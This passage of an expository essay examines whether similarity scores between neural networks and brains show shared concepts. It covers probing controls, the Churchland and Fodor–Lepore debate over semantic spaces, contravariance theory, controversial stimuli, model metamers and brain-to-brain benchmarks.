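A stricter test for regression leaves a whole category out of the fitting. A researcher could fit the size weights on fruit, tools and vehicles, then correlate predicted and rated size among animals. A decoder that had learned only which categories are large could not order the animals by size. A low correlation would be harder to interpret, because the embedding might represent animal size along a different direction from tool size.

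Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, argue more broadly against regression. They predicted 62 of the Binder properties from BERT's first-stage vectors, which do not yet depend on the sentence, and got a rank correlation of 0.74 on held-out words. They then replaced each rating with a meaningless number, the difference in length between the word and the name of the property (2 for "dog" and "taste"). BERT's vectors predicted these numbers almost as well, at 0.71.

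They think the false ratings scored well because many of them were tied. Another likely reason is that a decoder can do well by predicting nearly the same ratings for every word, if the correlation compares the order of properties within each word. In the false ratings, properties with long names get large numbers for most words. Real ratings have a similar pattern, since people probably experience most things more by sight than by taste. Correlating across words for one property at a time removes this advantage, because predicting the same value for every word then doesn't raise the score.

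Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured what share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the ratings remained its neighbours in the predicted ratings. The share was 56% for the real ratings, 30% for the length differences and 19% for random numbers. They conclude that regression recovers the similarities among words, not individual properties. Their results are a good reason to distrust a single correlation pooled over many properties, but they don't rule out that an embedding contains a particular property, such as size. Ruling that out would require testing each property separately within categories.

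### Control tasks

A decoder can also learn the answers itself, without much help from the embedding. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, compares a decoder to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. To measure the decoder's contribution, Hewitt and Liang give each word a random label and train the same type of decoder to predict it. In a study of parts of speech, "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective. The decoder's selectivity is:

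selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Hewitt and Liang found that linear decoders labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective. This is a reason to prefer the simpler of two decoders that predict the ratings equally well.

A decoder can have low selectivity even when it reads the answer from the representation rather than learning the task itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones, so it appeared unselective, although other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. A representation that identifies the word makes it easier for a decoder to look up the word's random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly objects that the best model for a control task memorises the labels and predicts the most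 common one for any new word.

High selectivity can also mislead, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the property. When all the test words are new, no decoder can predict their random labels. Herasimchyk and colleagues' decoder, for instance, scored 0.01 on random ratings. A decoder that used only whether a word meant an animal or a fruit would therefore look highly selective for size.

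A better control is to shuffle the ratings within each category, so that "cow" might get the size rating for "dog", and "melon" the one for "grape". The shuffled ratings keep the difference between animals and fruit but lose any other connection with the words. If the decoder predicts the shuffled ratings as accurately as the real ones, it has learned only the category.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control on a different problem. It trained decoders to predict which of a language model's internal states, recorded while the model reasoned step by step, would lead to a correct answer when inserted into the model. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a decoder could do well just by recognising a state's position in the reasoning. To rule this out, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All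 50 decoders in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A comparable result for size within categories would be strong evidence that an embedding contains more than category membership.

### Information that a model does not use

Passing all these controls would show that an embedding contains information about size, but not that a model uses it. GloVe is only a table of vectors, so only another system that takes those vectors as input could use the information. A language model's activations might contain information about a dog's size that has no effect on its answer to a question about dogs.

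To test whether a model uses a decoded direction, a researcher can move an embedding along it and see whether the model's answers change accordingly. In the five-animal example, adding the size direction (2, 1) to the dog's embedding moves the dog to (4, 1), the elephant's position. The dog's size projection rises from 4 to 9, but its danger projection also rises, from 2 to 7, because the two directions are not at right angles. A change in the model's answers about size would then be hard to attribute to size alone. In GloVe, the directions for different properties were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.095, so this problem may often be small.

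Xu and colleagues' ratings are better evidence that a model uses information about a property, since it has to use some of that information to rate the property well. But it may do so only when asked for a rating. Some evidence suggests that language models can rate sensory and social properties fairly well on request but, when producing words freely, don't draw on these properties as people do.

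### Properties that can fail

Testing for one named property at a time can show which properties an embedding is missing. Grand and colleagues recovered people's ratings of danger in every category where they tested them, but ratings of intelligence only in some. A single similarity score for all the words, such as RSA gives, would not have shown this difference.

This makes ratings useful for testing the claim that two systems represent the same features. A researcher could check whether a model rates dogs as less dangerous than wolves, larger than foxes and more likely to live in a house. The model might get only the third wrong, even if its overall arrangement of animals closely matched people's. The method covers only the properties that researchers think to ask about. A correct rating of danger also doesn't reveal whether the model bases it on teeth, attacks on people or the words that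 appear near "dog" in text.

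## Would identical geometry amount to identical concepts?

Suppose the distance between any two possible stimuli, whether pictures or words, were the same in a network and a person. Noise, chance and a poor choice of stimuli could no longer explain their perfect similarity score. Whether they shared the concept DOG would then depend on what makes a concept the concept it is. Philosophers debated much the same question in the 1990s.

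### Meaning as position

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the brain represents things as points in a space of activation, and that points lie close together when their meanings are close. According to *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* (Kieval, 2022), Churchland held that a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other meaningful points. DOG would then be whatever point lies at the right distances from WOLF, LORRY and every other concept, and two systems with all the same distances would have the same concepts.

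In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) credit this view with explaining why different people's similarity judgements tend to agree, why people identify a word faster after a related word, and why they treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

In "Representation is representation of similarities" (1998), the vision researcher Shimon Edelman defended a related idea, that the visual system represents a shape by how similar it is to a number of reference shapes. An unfamiliar animal might be very like a dog, less like a horse and not at all like a lorry, and those three values would represent it. Unlike Churchland's view, Edelman's refers to the outside world from the start, because the similarities inside the system have to match similarities among the shapes themselves. In a talk on similarity spaces, Raizada places Edelman's idea alongside the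 work of Churchland and of Laakso and Cottrell, in a tradition that goes back to Roger Shepard in 1962.

### The colour networks

In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that a position means nothing until one knows which space it is in. Two people have the same space only if its dimensions stand for the same properties in both. But saying that they do assumes that the two people already share some meanings, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

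Fodor and Lepore also objected that Churchland's view leads to semantic holism, on which the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. What someone means by "dog" would then depend on what they mean by "light bulb". They thought this would make communication and language learning impossible.

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that a representation's relations to other representations determine its meaning, but argued that researchers can measure whether two systems have the same relations. They proposed comparing the distances between points and ignoring what the dimensions stand for. To test this, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four codes, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the senses of different species.

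| Code | What the network received for each sample | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The intensity of light at 12 wavelengths, scaled to between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | The same intensities as eight-digit binary numbers | 96 |
| Gaussian | Each intensity as a bump of activity spread over five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627 | 3 |

They trained five networks on each code, all with three hidden units between the inputs and outputs. They then correlated the networks' hidden-layer distances over all 196,251 pairs of samples. The correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same code, above 0.8 between networks with different codes among the real, binary and Gaussian ones, and somewhat lower between those networks and the sequential ones.

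In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell used only the real and sequential codes and varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, networks of different sizes correlated at 0.93 on average if they used the same code. Networks with different codes correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

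Laakso and Cottrell concluded that their measure was the kind of test of similar content that Fodor and Lepore had demanded, and Churchland called their work a decisive answer to the challenge. Kieval points out that Kriegeskorte and colleagues later cited this work as an inspiration for representational similarity analysis (RSA), which follows almost the same procedure.

The experiments are good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at the same geometry. They are weaker evidence that networks with different senses can do so, because three of the codes were already alike before any training. The real and Gaussian codes correlated at nearly 1, and the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential code was almost unrelated to the others, and it matched poorly in the second experiment. All the networks also had to sort their inputs into the same five classes,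 so some of the agreement would come just from keeping those classes apart.

The sequential networks received no information about light. The list was sorted by colour, with 115 reds first, so a network could learn to answer "red" to the numbers 001 to 115. Even if its distances had matched those of the other networks perfectly, it would be odd to credit it with the concept RED rather than a concept of early places in a list.

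### What do the dimensions stand for?

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had confused neural space, where each dimension is the activity of one nerve cell, with semantic space, where each dimension is a property, such as being heavy. They had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, but Churchland had explained how creatures with different numbers of nerve cells can be in similar brain states. They saw no reason to assume that creatures with matching brain states would have matching concepts.

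Fodor and Lepore give the example of two people with the concept ROCK. One person's semantic space has only three dimensions, for hardness, colour and weight. The other's also has dimensions for animacy and abstractness, and this person believes that rocks are more animate than turtles and as abstract as numbers. The two concepts occupy the same place on the three shared dimensions, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that the concepts are similar. The extra dimensions would change some of the distances, so this isn't a case of identical geometry. The example does apply to real studies, where the stimuli may not vary in the property on which two systems differ.

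Fodor and Lepore's harder question is where the dimensions get their meaning. If a concept such as DOG gets its content from its place on dimensions such as furriness, furriness cannot get its content from its relation to DOG. Placing furriness in another space raises the same question about that space's dimensions. As they understand him, Churchland came to rely on causes, so that a dimension stands for redness because red things activate it. They reply that DOG could then stand for dogs because dogs activate it, and its position in the space would no longer be needed to explain its content.

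Churchland could answer that the dimensions need no meaning of their own because only relative positions matter. The view is consistent, but it implies holism, on which each concept depends on its relations to all the others. Holism causes no difficulty when two systems match perfectly. But some distances will differ between any two real systems, and on a strict version of the view, a disagreement about lorries would slightly change DOG as well. Two people would then have similar concepts but hardly ever the same ones.

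Kieval describes an alternative that many neural network researchers have preferred, in which clusters of points carry the content. Two networks can both have a cluster for dogs even if they arrange the dogs within it differently. This avoids the holism, but something must still make each cluster stand for dogs rather than something else.

### Swapping animals and objects

The distances alone cannot do this, as the elephant, mouse, lorry and thimble show. In the original coordinates, before any stretching, the first number stands for animacy and the second for size. Reversing the sign of the first number gives a mirror image of the system:

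| Object | Original system | Mirror system |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Mouse | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Lorry | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Thimble | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The mirror system responds to the elephant exactly as the original responds to the lorry, and to the mouse as the original responds to the thimble. Yet every distance is the same in both systems. For example, the elephant is 2 from the mouse, 2 from the lorry and 2.83 from the thimble in each. CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances both give a score of 1.

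Someone who had only the distances could not tell which points were the animals. The points form a square, and eight of the 24 ways to assign the four objects to its corners produce the same table of distances. The table would also fit four towns at the corners of a square.

Real geometries are arguably much less symmetrical. If a system places animals closer to one another than it places tools, swapping the two groups changes the distances. With 1,854 objects, there may be only one pairing of two systems' points that preserves every distance. This pairing would show which points correspond, but not what either system represents. A person can match the points on two copies of an unlabelled map without knowing which country they show.

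Externalists hold that content depends on relations to things outside the system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there and a person on Earth could be in the same inner state, but externalists would say they are thinking about different liquids. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, list externalism among the philosophical ideas that have influenced psychologists' theories of concepts.

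### The stimuli as an external anchor

RSA uses more than the distances, because it pairs the two systems' responses by stimulus. Laakso and Cottrell explicitly assume that they can label each point with the stimulus that produced it. The first row of both tables belongs to the elephant because the elephant caused both responses. This is the kind of relation to the world that externalists ask for. It rules out the four towns and makes the mirror system look harmless. Animals produce a first number of 1 in one system and −1 in the other, so each system has a state that animals cause, and the systems differ only in their code.

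But a label identifies the stimulus, not the property the system responds to. A photograph of a dog also shows fur, a muzzle and perhaps a lawn, any of which the system could be responding to. The pixel-reading networks scored high even with every photograph correctly paired. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* argues that only a holist could say such systems have similar concepts.

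This objection is weaker if the match covers every possible stimulus, because some pictures would then reveal which system relied on the pixel. With correct pairing and unlimited stimuli, the two systems could differ in what they respond to only in ways that no stimulus could reveal. No actual experiment comes close to these conditions.

The labels also don't record what a system does with its response. Suppose the later stages of both systems treat a positive first number as a sign of life. The original system would then treat the elephant as alive and the mirror system would treat the lorry as alive, even though the score at the earlier stage would still be 1.

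An externalist would also want to know how each system came to respond as it does. Kieval notes that on one influential theory, a state represents what it has the function of tracking. A person learns about dogs by meeting them, while an image network learns from photographs that people have labelled. The network's response might have the function of tracking dogs, pictures of dogs or the label "dog", and we cannot tell which function it has by showing both systems the same photographs.

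### Hearts and kidneys

Some properties always occur together. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, roughly speaking. If one system sorted animals by whether they had a heart and another by whether they had kidneys, they would sort every animal the same way, and the distances between their representations of animals could be identical. The concepts are still different, since someone can believe that an animal has a heart while wondering whether it has kidneys.

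Adding more animals wouldn't help. A patient who has lost both kidneys is an exception to the rule, but an ordinary photograph wouldn't show it. Sentences are more useful because a researcher can describe a creature with a heart and no kidneys and see whether the two systems respond differently.

No consistent description could separate some pairs of properties. For example, a closed figure with three straight sides must also have three angles. If having three sides and having three angles are different concepts, the difference must lie in how a system reasons with them. Theories that appeal only to causes have the same difficulty, because any such figure that causes a response to its three sides also has three angles.

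### Combining concepts and acting on them

When people combine concepts, each concept has to contribute the same thing every time. "Brown" contributes the same thing to "brown dog" as to "brown cat", which is how people understand phrases they have never heard. Fodor and Lepore argue that similar meanings can't replace identical ones in this role, because similarity isn't transitive. Cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not similar to explosions.

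Two systems can also have identical geometries for single words but combine the words differently. Suppose both represent "dog" as (3, 0), "cat" as (2, 0) and "brown" as (0, 1). One adds the vectors of the two words in a phrase, so "brown dog" is (3, 1). The other keeps only the noun's vector, so "brown dog" is (3, 0), the same as "dog". Their RSA score on single words is 1. Testing phrases would expose the difference, but no test can include every phrase in a language, so a researcher would have to infer the rule from the phrases tested.

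Concepts also guide action. Someone who wants a diamond will not usually settle for an imitation, however similar it looks. Fodor and Lepore point out that much of thinking consists of responding very differently to similar situations, such as a landscape with a tiger in it and one without. Two systems could both place these landscapes close together even if only one system would flee from the tiger.

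The effect of a response depends on the rest of the system. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of nerve cells whose activity makes an animal flee. If the same cells, connected to one another in the same way, were part of a larger brain, their activity might have a different effect or none. An observer who compared only those cells would find the same geometry in both brains.

### Same geometry, same mechanism?

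Researchers also use similarity scores to argue that a network explains how the brain recognises objects. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and activities that produce a phenomenon and how they are organised. Kieval argues that RSA can contribute to such an explanation even if the evidence doesn't settle what the representations are about.

On Kieval's account, the score tests whether the network and the brain share a causal pattern, a regularity that allows efficient prediction without all the physical details. For example, a computer chess game is far easier to predict from the positions of the pieces than from the pixels on the screen. If the network and the brain form the same clusters, researchers can experiment on the network and draw cautious conclusions about the brain.

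One objection from the philosophy of science is that saying two systems share a geometry is not a definite claim about mechanism until someone shows which distance measure matters for the brain's processing. For example, Euclidean distance includes differences in overall response strength, which later brain areas could use to tell animals from objects, but correlation distance leaves them out.

The choice of distance measure affected the conclusions of a 2014 study by Ramírez and colleagues. They scanned a brain area that responds to faces while people looked at faces turned to five angles. With correlation distance, the results favoured the hypothesis that each cell prefers a single angle, but with Euclidean distance, they fit equally well with the hypothesis that cells respond alike to a face turned left and a face turned right.

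The geometry also depends on the choice of voxels. Kieval reproduces an analysis of inferior temporal cortex in which the division between faces and bodies almost disappeared when the analysis included 10,000 voxels. "Identical geometry" therefore always means identical by a particular distance measure, over a particular set of voxels or units. Researchers could find the relevant distance measure by checking which one best predicts the errors that systems make, much as Bo and colleagues compared similarity scores with the behaviour of networks.

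This objection weakens the claim that current networks explain the brain's mechanism, but two systems might share a concept while using different mechanisms. Kieval's defence also gives limited support to the claim that two systems share a concept, because it partly relies on setting aside questions of content.

### What each theory of concepts implies

The next table assumes a perfect match on every stimulus, with the responses correctly paired.

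| Theory | What makes two concepts the same | What a perfect match would show |
|---|---|---|
| Holism about position | The same relations to all other concepts | The systems have the same concepts |
| Structural resemblance | Relations among inner states that correspond to the same structure in the world | The same concepts, if that structure is what both systems represent |
| Prototype theory | The same typical examples and the same boundary | The same similarity to any given example, but not necessarily the same boundary |
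| Externalism | The right causal or historical relation to the same things | Both respond to the same stimuli, but their environments and histories could still give them different concepts |
| Inferential role | The same part in reasoning and decisions | The same information is available, but the systems may use it differently |

A perfect match is therefore enough for identical concepts only on the first theory, and nearly enough on the second. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to test structural theories, including Churchland's, against rivals such as the cluster-based account. Such tests can show whether networks have the structure a theory requires, but not whether that structure is enough for having a concept.

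Under prototype theory, two systems with identical geometry could still draw a concept's boundary in different places. Both could place a wolf at a distance of 2 from a typical dog, while one counts everything within 1 as a dog and the other everything within 3. Only the second would classify the wolf as a dog. A researcher could test for this difference by asking both systems to classify the wolf.

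Some philosophers combine the last two theories in the table, holding that content has both a causal part and an inferential part. On their view, even if we found a perfect match, we would still need to know what each system's responses have come to track and what the system infers from them.

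## What would make a high score stronger evidence?

A high similarity score supports the claim that a network and a person share a concept only if the score would probably have been lower had they not shared it. Suppose a score is 90% likely to be high if both have the concept DOG, and 80% likely to be high if the network relies on a shortcut, such as the backgrounds of the photographs. A researcher who began with even odds should then be only 53% confident that they share the concept. If the score were only 10% likely to be high with the shortcut, the researcher could be 90% confident.

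Shuffling the stimuli can rule out chance as the explanation for a high score, and resampling them shows how much the score depends on the choice of stimuli. Neither method shows whether the score comes from a shared concept or a shortcut if both would produce a high score. To decide between them, researchers need either a theoretical reason to think that shortcuts are rare or a test on which a shared concept and a shortcut would produce different results.

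### Hard tasks leave fewer solutions

A network could tell dogs from lorries by fur, wheels or outline, but it has far fewer ways to recognise a hundred breeds of dog from any angle and in any light. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins described this in 2024 as the contravariance principle. For networks of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so two systems that succeed at it are more likely to be alike. If recognising objects is hard enough, a network's similarity to the brain is probably not a coincidence.

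*Contravariance Theory* turns this idea into theorems. Its main theorem is that two networks must match unit by unit if they are linear transformations of each other at two successive layers. The elephant, mouse, lorry and thimble example illustrates this. One system has a unit for animacy and one for size, and the rotated system has units for their sum and difference. Both then apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

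| Object | Original units | After ReLU | Rotated units | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Mouse | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Lorry | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Thimble | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before ReLU, each system is a linear transformation of the other. After ReLU, the rotated system represents the lorry and the thimble identically, so no weighted sum of its units can separate them, and the two systems are no longer linear transformations of each other.

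The theorem holds only for units that the task uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs push it both above and below zero and the next layer depends on its output. Suppose a layer has 100 units, and no network of the same design can solve the task with fewer than 60 used units in that layer. At least 60 of the 100 units must then have a counterpart in the other network. A harder task requires more used units, which guarantees that more units have counterparts.

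A further theorem shows that even if two networks are known only to be linear remixes of each other at a late layer, their units must match at the earlier layers, apart from rare combinations of weights. This requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units. It also assumes that training doesn't favor those rare combinations. *Contravariance Theory* leaves both assumptions to be tested, in brains and in artificial networks. In Transformers, the theorems don't guarantee a unit-by-unit match in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on.

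Two networks with matching units can still get a low RSA score, because one may have more copies of some units than the other. The paper shows that a table of similarities can be split into a core that the task determines and a remainder that comes from these differences in copy number, and that the remainder can dominate the score. Recording from a biased sample of nerve cells has the same effect. A low RSA score is therefore weak evidence that two systems solved a task differently. The paper also predicts that, among networks that do well on hard tasks, linear predictivity should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues found the reverse, but their sample included many poorly performing networks.

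The theorems strengthen the inference from linear similarity to shared features, because fewer shortcuts can solve a hard task. The networks of Dujmović and colleagues fit this account, since adding a pixel that revealed each image's category made their task easy. But the theorems apply to networks that already match at some layer on the inputs of one task. People use their concept of a dog for much more than classifying photographs, and a network trained on photographs may answer differently from people on other images.

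### Stimuli that make models disagree

Networks that accurately classify ordinary photographs agree on most of them, even if they rely on different features. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. This works because owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. Such a network could be more accurate than one that uses the animals' appearance, but less like a person.

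They proposed comparing models on images that the models classify differently. For two models A and B, and two classes such as dog and wolf, an image's controversiality is the smallest of four numbers:

- the probability that A gives to dog;
- 1 minus the probability that A gives to wolf;
- the probability that B gives to wolf;
- 1 minus the probability that B gives to dog.

If model A gives dog 0.9 and wolf 0.05, while model B gives wolf 0.85 and dog 0.1, the score is 0.85. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise this score. People then judge the image, and because they can't agree with both models, their answers must count against at least one.

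In the first experiment, Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. The best model had learned how images of each digit vary, and chose the digit most likely to have produced the image. Models that had learned only to label images generally did worse. When two of these models disagreed about an image, people often saw no digit in it, which counted against both models.

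The second experiment compared seven models with 60 people, using small photographs of ten kinds of object. The best model had learned both to label images and to estimate how likely an image was. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment. The best model in the first experiment predicted people's answers on ordinary digits less well than the models that only labelled images, so a test using only ordinary digits would have favoured different models.

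People's failure to see a digit in noise doesn't show where they draw the line between two digits. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by searching only among the outputs of an image generator trained on photographs, so their images contained object-like shapes. They tested four networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the network. Earlier studies had found that such networks match human and monkey vision better in some respects.

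They made 1,008 images that pairs of these networks classified differently, such as one that the first network labeled a golden retriever and the second labeled a lion. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image. The majority choice of the other nine predicted a person's choice 85–87% of the time. On the images designed to expose it, each network matched people's choices only 49–51% of the time. The match was no better on images that all ten people classified the same way.

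The method forces the average over the four networks to be about 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks. But one network could have done much better than the others. If it had matched people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged about 38%. The result is good evidence against all four networks, but the 50% figure does not measure how human-like such networks are in general. On images designed to separate the other networks, the four agreed with people 65–72% of the time.

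Controversial stimuli can also test models of similarity judgements. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six networks with the same design but trained on different tasks. Such models often make indistinguishable predictions for randomly chosen faces, so the researchers added pairs of faces on which the networks' predictions differed. They then compared the predictions with 864 people's ratings of how different the faces in each pair looked. Networks trained to identify faces, classify objects or recover the causes of a face's appearance, such as its shape and lighting, matched people's ratings most reliably.

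A model that predicts people's choices on controversial stimuli supports a stronger claim than a high score on ordinary ones. It suggests that the model's agreement with people carries over to new items and guides the same decisions. The test rules out a shortcut that works only on familiar kinds of pictures, provided that a rival model doesn't use the same one. If both models recognised dogs by the grass around them, they would agree about a dog indoors, so a search for pictures on which they disagree would not favour that one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* recommends stimuli of this kind as one way to tell apart models that fit people's choices equally well.

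### Images that a network treats as the same

Two stimuli are metamers for a system if they differ physically but produce the same response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks and tested whether people recognised them. They recorded a layer's response to a photograph of, say, a dog. They then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same response in that layer. Later layers receive their input from that layer, so they also respond to the two images alike.

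A metamer is an image generated to produce nearly the same activity in a network layer as a natural image, such as a photo of a dog. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognise a dog, people should recognise the metamer as a dog. In one set of experiments, people sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers well, but were near chance on metamers from the last layers. Many of these last-layer metamers looked like noise. Metamers from speech networks gave similar results when people had to identify a spoken word.

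Training without labels didn't solve the problem, and neither did training that made networks rely less on texture. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images.

Networks that scored well on the usual measures did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. When Feather and colleagues ran their first experiment, four of the five networks ranked in the top 11 on a benchmark of brain prediction. For the speech networks, the correlation between how recognisable a layer's metamers were and how well that layer predicted auditory cortex was −0.06. Feather and colleagues reached similar conclusions using RSA.

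Ordinary stimuli can't reveal this mismatch because they don't include the metamers. If a researcher added a noise-like metamer of a dog image to the stimulus set, the network would represent the two images almost identically, but a person would judge them to be very different. The similarity score would then fall, although neither system had changed.

Other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers that people couldn't recognise. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks detect. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested this idea by fitting metamers to several networks at once. Metamers from the late layers of a single network were unrecognisable, but those fitted to several networks could look natural and recognisable. Representations shared by several networks may therefore be closer to human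 perception than those of any single network.

People might also have blind spots of their own, though Feather and colleagues doubt that these are inevitable, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks. They couldn't make metamers for an individual person, because that would require detailed access to the person's brain. *MAME* reduces the need for such access by using people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers.

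Recognisable metamers support the claim that a network and a person group the same images together, including images unlike any photograph. A network that sorts ordinary dogs correctly but also treats some visual noise as a dog would fail this test. A system that copied its input would pass, because only the original image would produce the same response, but it would have no category of dogs. Researchers therefore also need to test whether the network can tell dogs from other things.

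### Changing one property

An intervention changes a property that supposedly explains a match, to test whether judgements change as predicted. Suppose a network and a group of people both pick the lorry as the odd one out among a dog, a wolf and a lorry 79% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the dog and the wolf are similar only in the shape of their muzzles, hiding the dog's muzzle should make all three choices equally likely, so the lorry should be picked 33% of the time. If the network's rate falls to 33% and people's stays at 79%, the two made the same original choice for different reasons.

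Altering one property of a stimulus tests the same-features claim more directly than controversial stimuli do, because the researcher states in advance which feature matters. It also excludes a second-order confound, as long as the change separates the two features. However, it is difficult to alter only one property; shaving a dog, for example, changes its outline as well as its texture.

Mahner and colleagues altered pictures in this way, but used them only to test a network's dimensions. To show that people use the same dimensions, researchers would need to test people on the altered pictures too.

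Another approach uses a network to design changes to images that should affect how people see them. According to *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), Gaziv and colleagues found that small changes designed to fool ordinary networks don't affect human perception, but those designed with adversarially trained networks can disrupt it considerably. The paper describes generating digits near the boundaries between networks' classes, such as images between a 3 and a 7, then bringing the networks closer to human perception and using them to make images intended to shift people's decisions.

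A predicted shift in people's decisions is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researcher caused it. But Reznik and colleagues point out that this effect requires only a partial match. A network might represent one direction that makes a dog look more like a wolf and still have the boundary between dogs and wolves in the wrong place.

Researchers can also remove information from a network's representation and test whether it then predicts brain activity less well. In Jia's analysis of language models, removing information seemed to make predictions worse in 2,710 of 4,320 comparisons before further controls. A general drop doesn't identify a shared process, because removing almost any useful information could cause it. Stronger evidence would be a double dissociation, in which removing one kind of information mainly harms the prediction of one brain response and removing another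 kind mainly harms the prediction of a different response. Only one of 300 such tests succeeded. Even a success would not show that the brain depends on the same information, because the method changes only the predictor.

### As similar as two brains

Two people's brains don't match perfectly, so it may be unreasonable to expect a network to match either of them perfectly. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should be as similar to a brain as brains are to one another. The name refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The new test covers internal representations as well as behaviour, and works as follows:

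1. Compute the similarity between every pair of brains, corrected for measurement noise.
2. Compute the similarity between the model and each brain in the same way.
3. Test whether the two sets of scores differ significantly.
4. Pass the model if they don't, and if its scores are not systematically lower.

The same score can look much stronger or weaker depending on the standard it is compared with. Suppose that repeated recordings from one person set a ceiling of 0.8, two people's brains have a similarity score of 0.6, and a model's score with those brains is 0.55. The model reaches 69% of the ceiling but 92% of the similarity between the two brains.

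Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% by the brain-to-brain standard on common recordings from inferior temporal cortex. They conclude that researchers need new benchmarks for object recognition, since these recordings leave models little room to improve. Models fall well short of the standard in part of the primate frontal cortex and in RSA comparisons with human auditory cortex.

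The test can be too easy to pass if there are few brains. With two monkeys, there is one brain-to-brain score and two model-to-brain scores. Even if both model scores are lower, chance would rank the brain-to-brain score first a third of the time, so no rank test could find a significant difference. That would leave only a comparison of averages from three scores. A safer test would require evidence that the model falls short of the brain-to-brain score by no more than a small amount set in advance.

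Flexible fitting also makes a high score easier to achieve. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) first find the strictest kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's. They then allow only that kind of mapping between model and brain, and apply it in both directions. Predicting the model from the brain excludes models that predict the brain well only because they contain many extra features, since the brain would not predict those features. The results favoured networks whose units have positions in space, like cells in the cortex. Thobani and colleagues argue that predicting accurately therefore need not conflict with identifying the right mechanism.

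Passing the brain-to-brain test supports the claim that, by one measure, a model represents the tested stimuli as a typical brain does. The test keeps people from dismissing a low score as noise or demanding more similarity from a model than from a person, but a shared confound could still explain a pass. Before subtracting his controls, Jia found 809 comparisons in which a language model reached at least a quarter of the brain-to-brain ceiling, but none met his full criterion.

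Feather and colleagues accept that each similarity measure defines a different test. A model could be indistinguishable from a brain under RSA but fail under a measure that compares individual units. The stimuli matter just as much, because a network that relies on a shortcut could pass on any set of pictures where the shortcut works.

Reznik and colleagues applied a similar standard to behaviour on controversial images, which were chosen to be difficult. They tested 17 more adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the images. Two people agreed on an image 81.3% of the time on average, but a network and a person agreed only 67.3% of the time. Networks that were less affected by small changes to pictures did not match people's choices significantly better.
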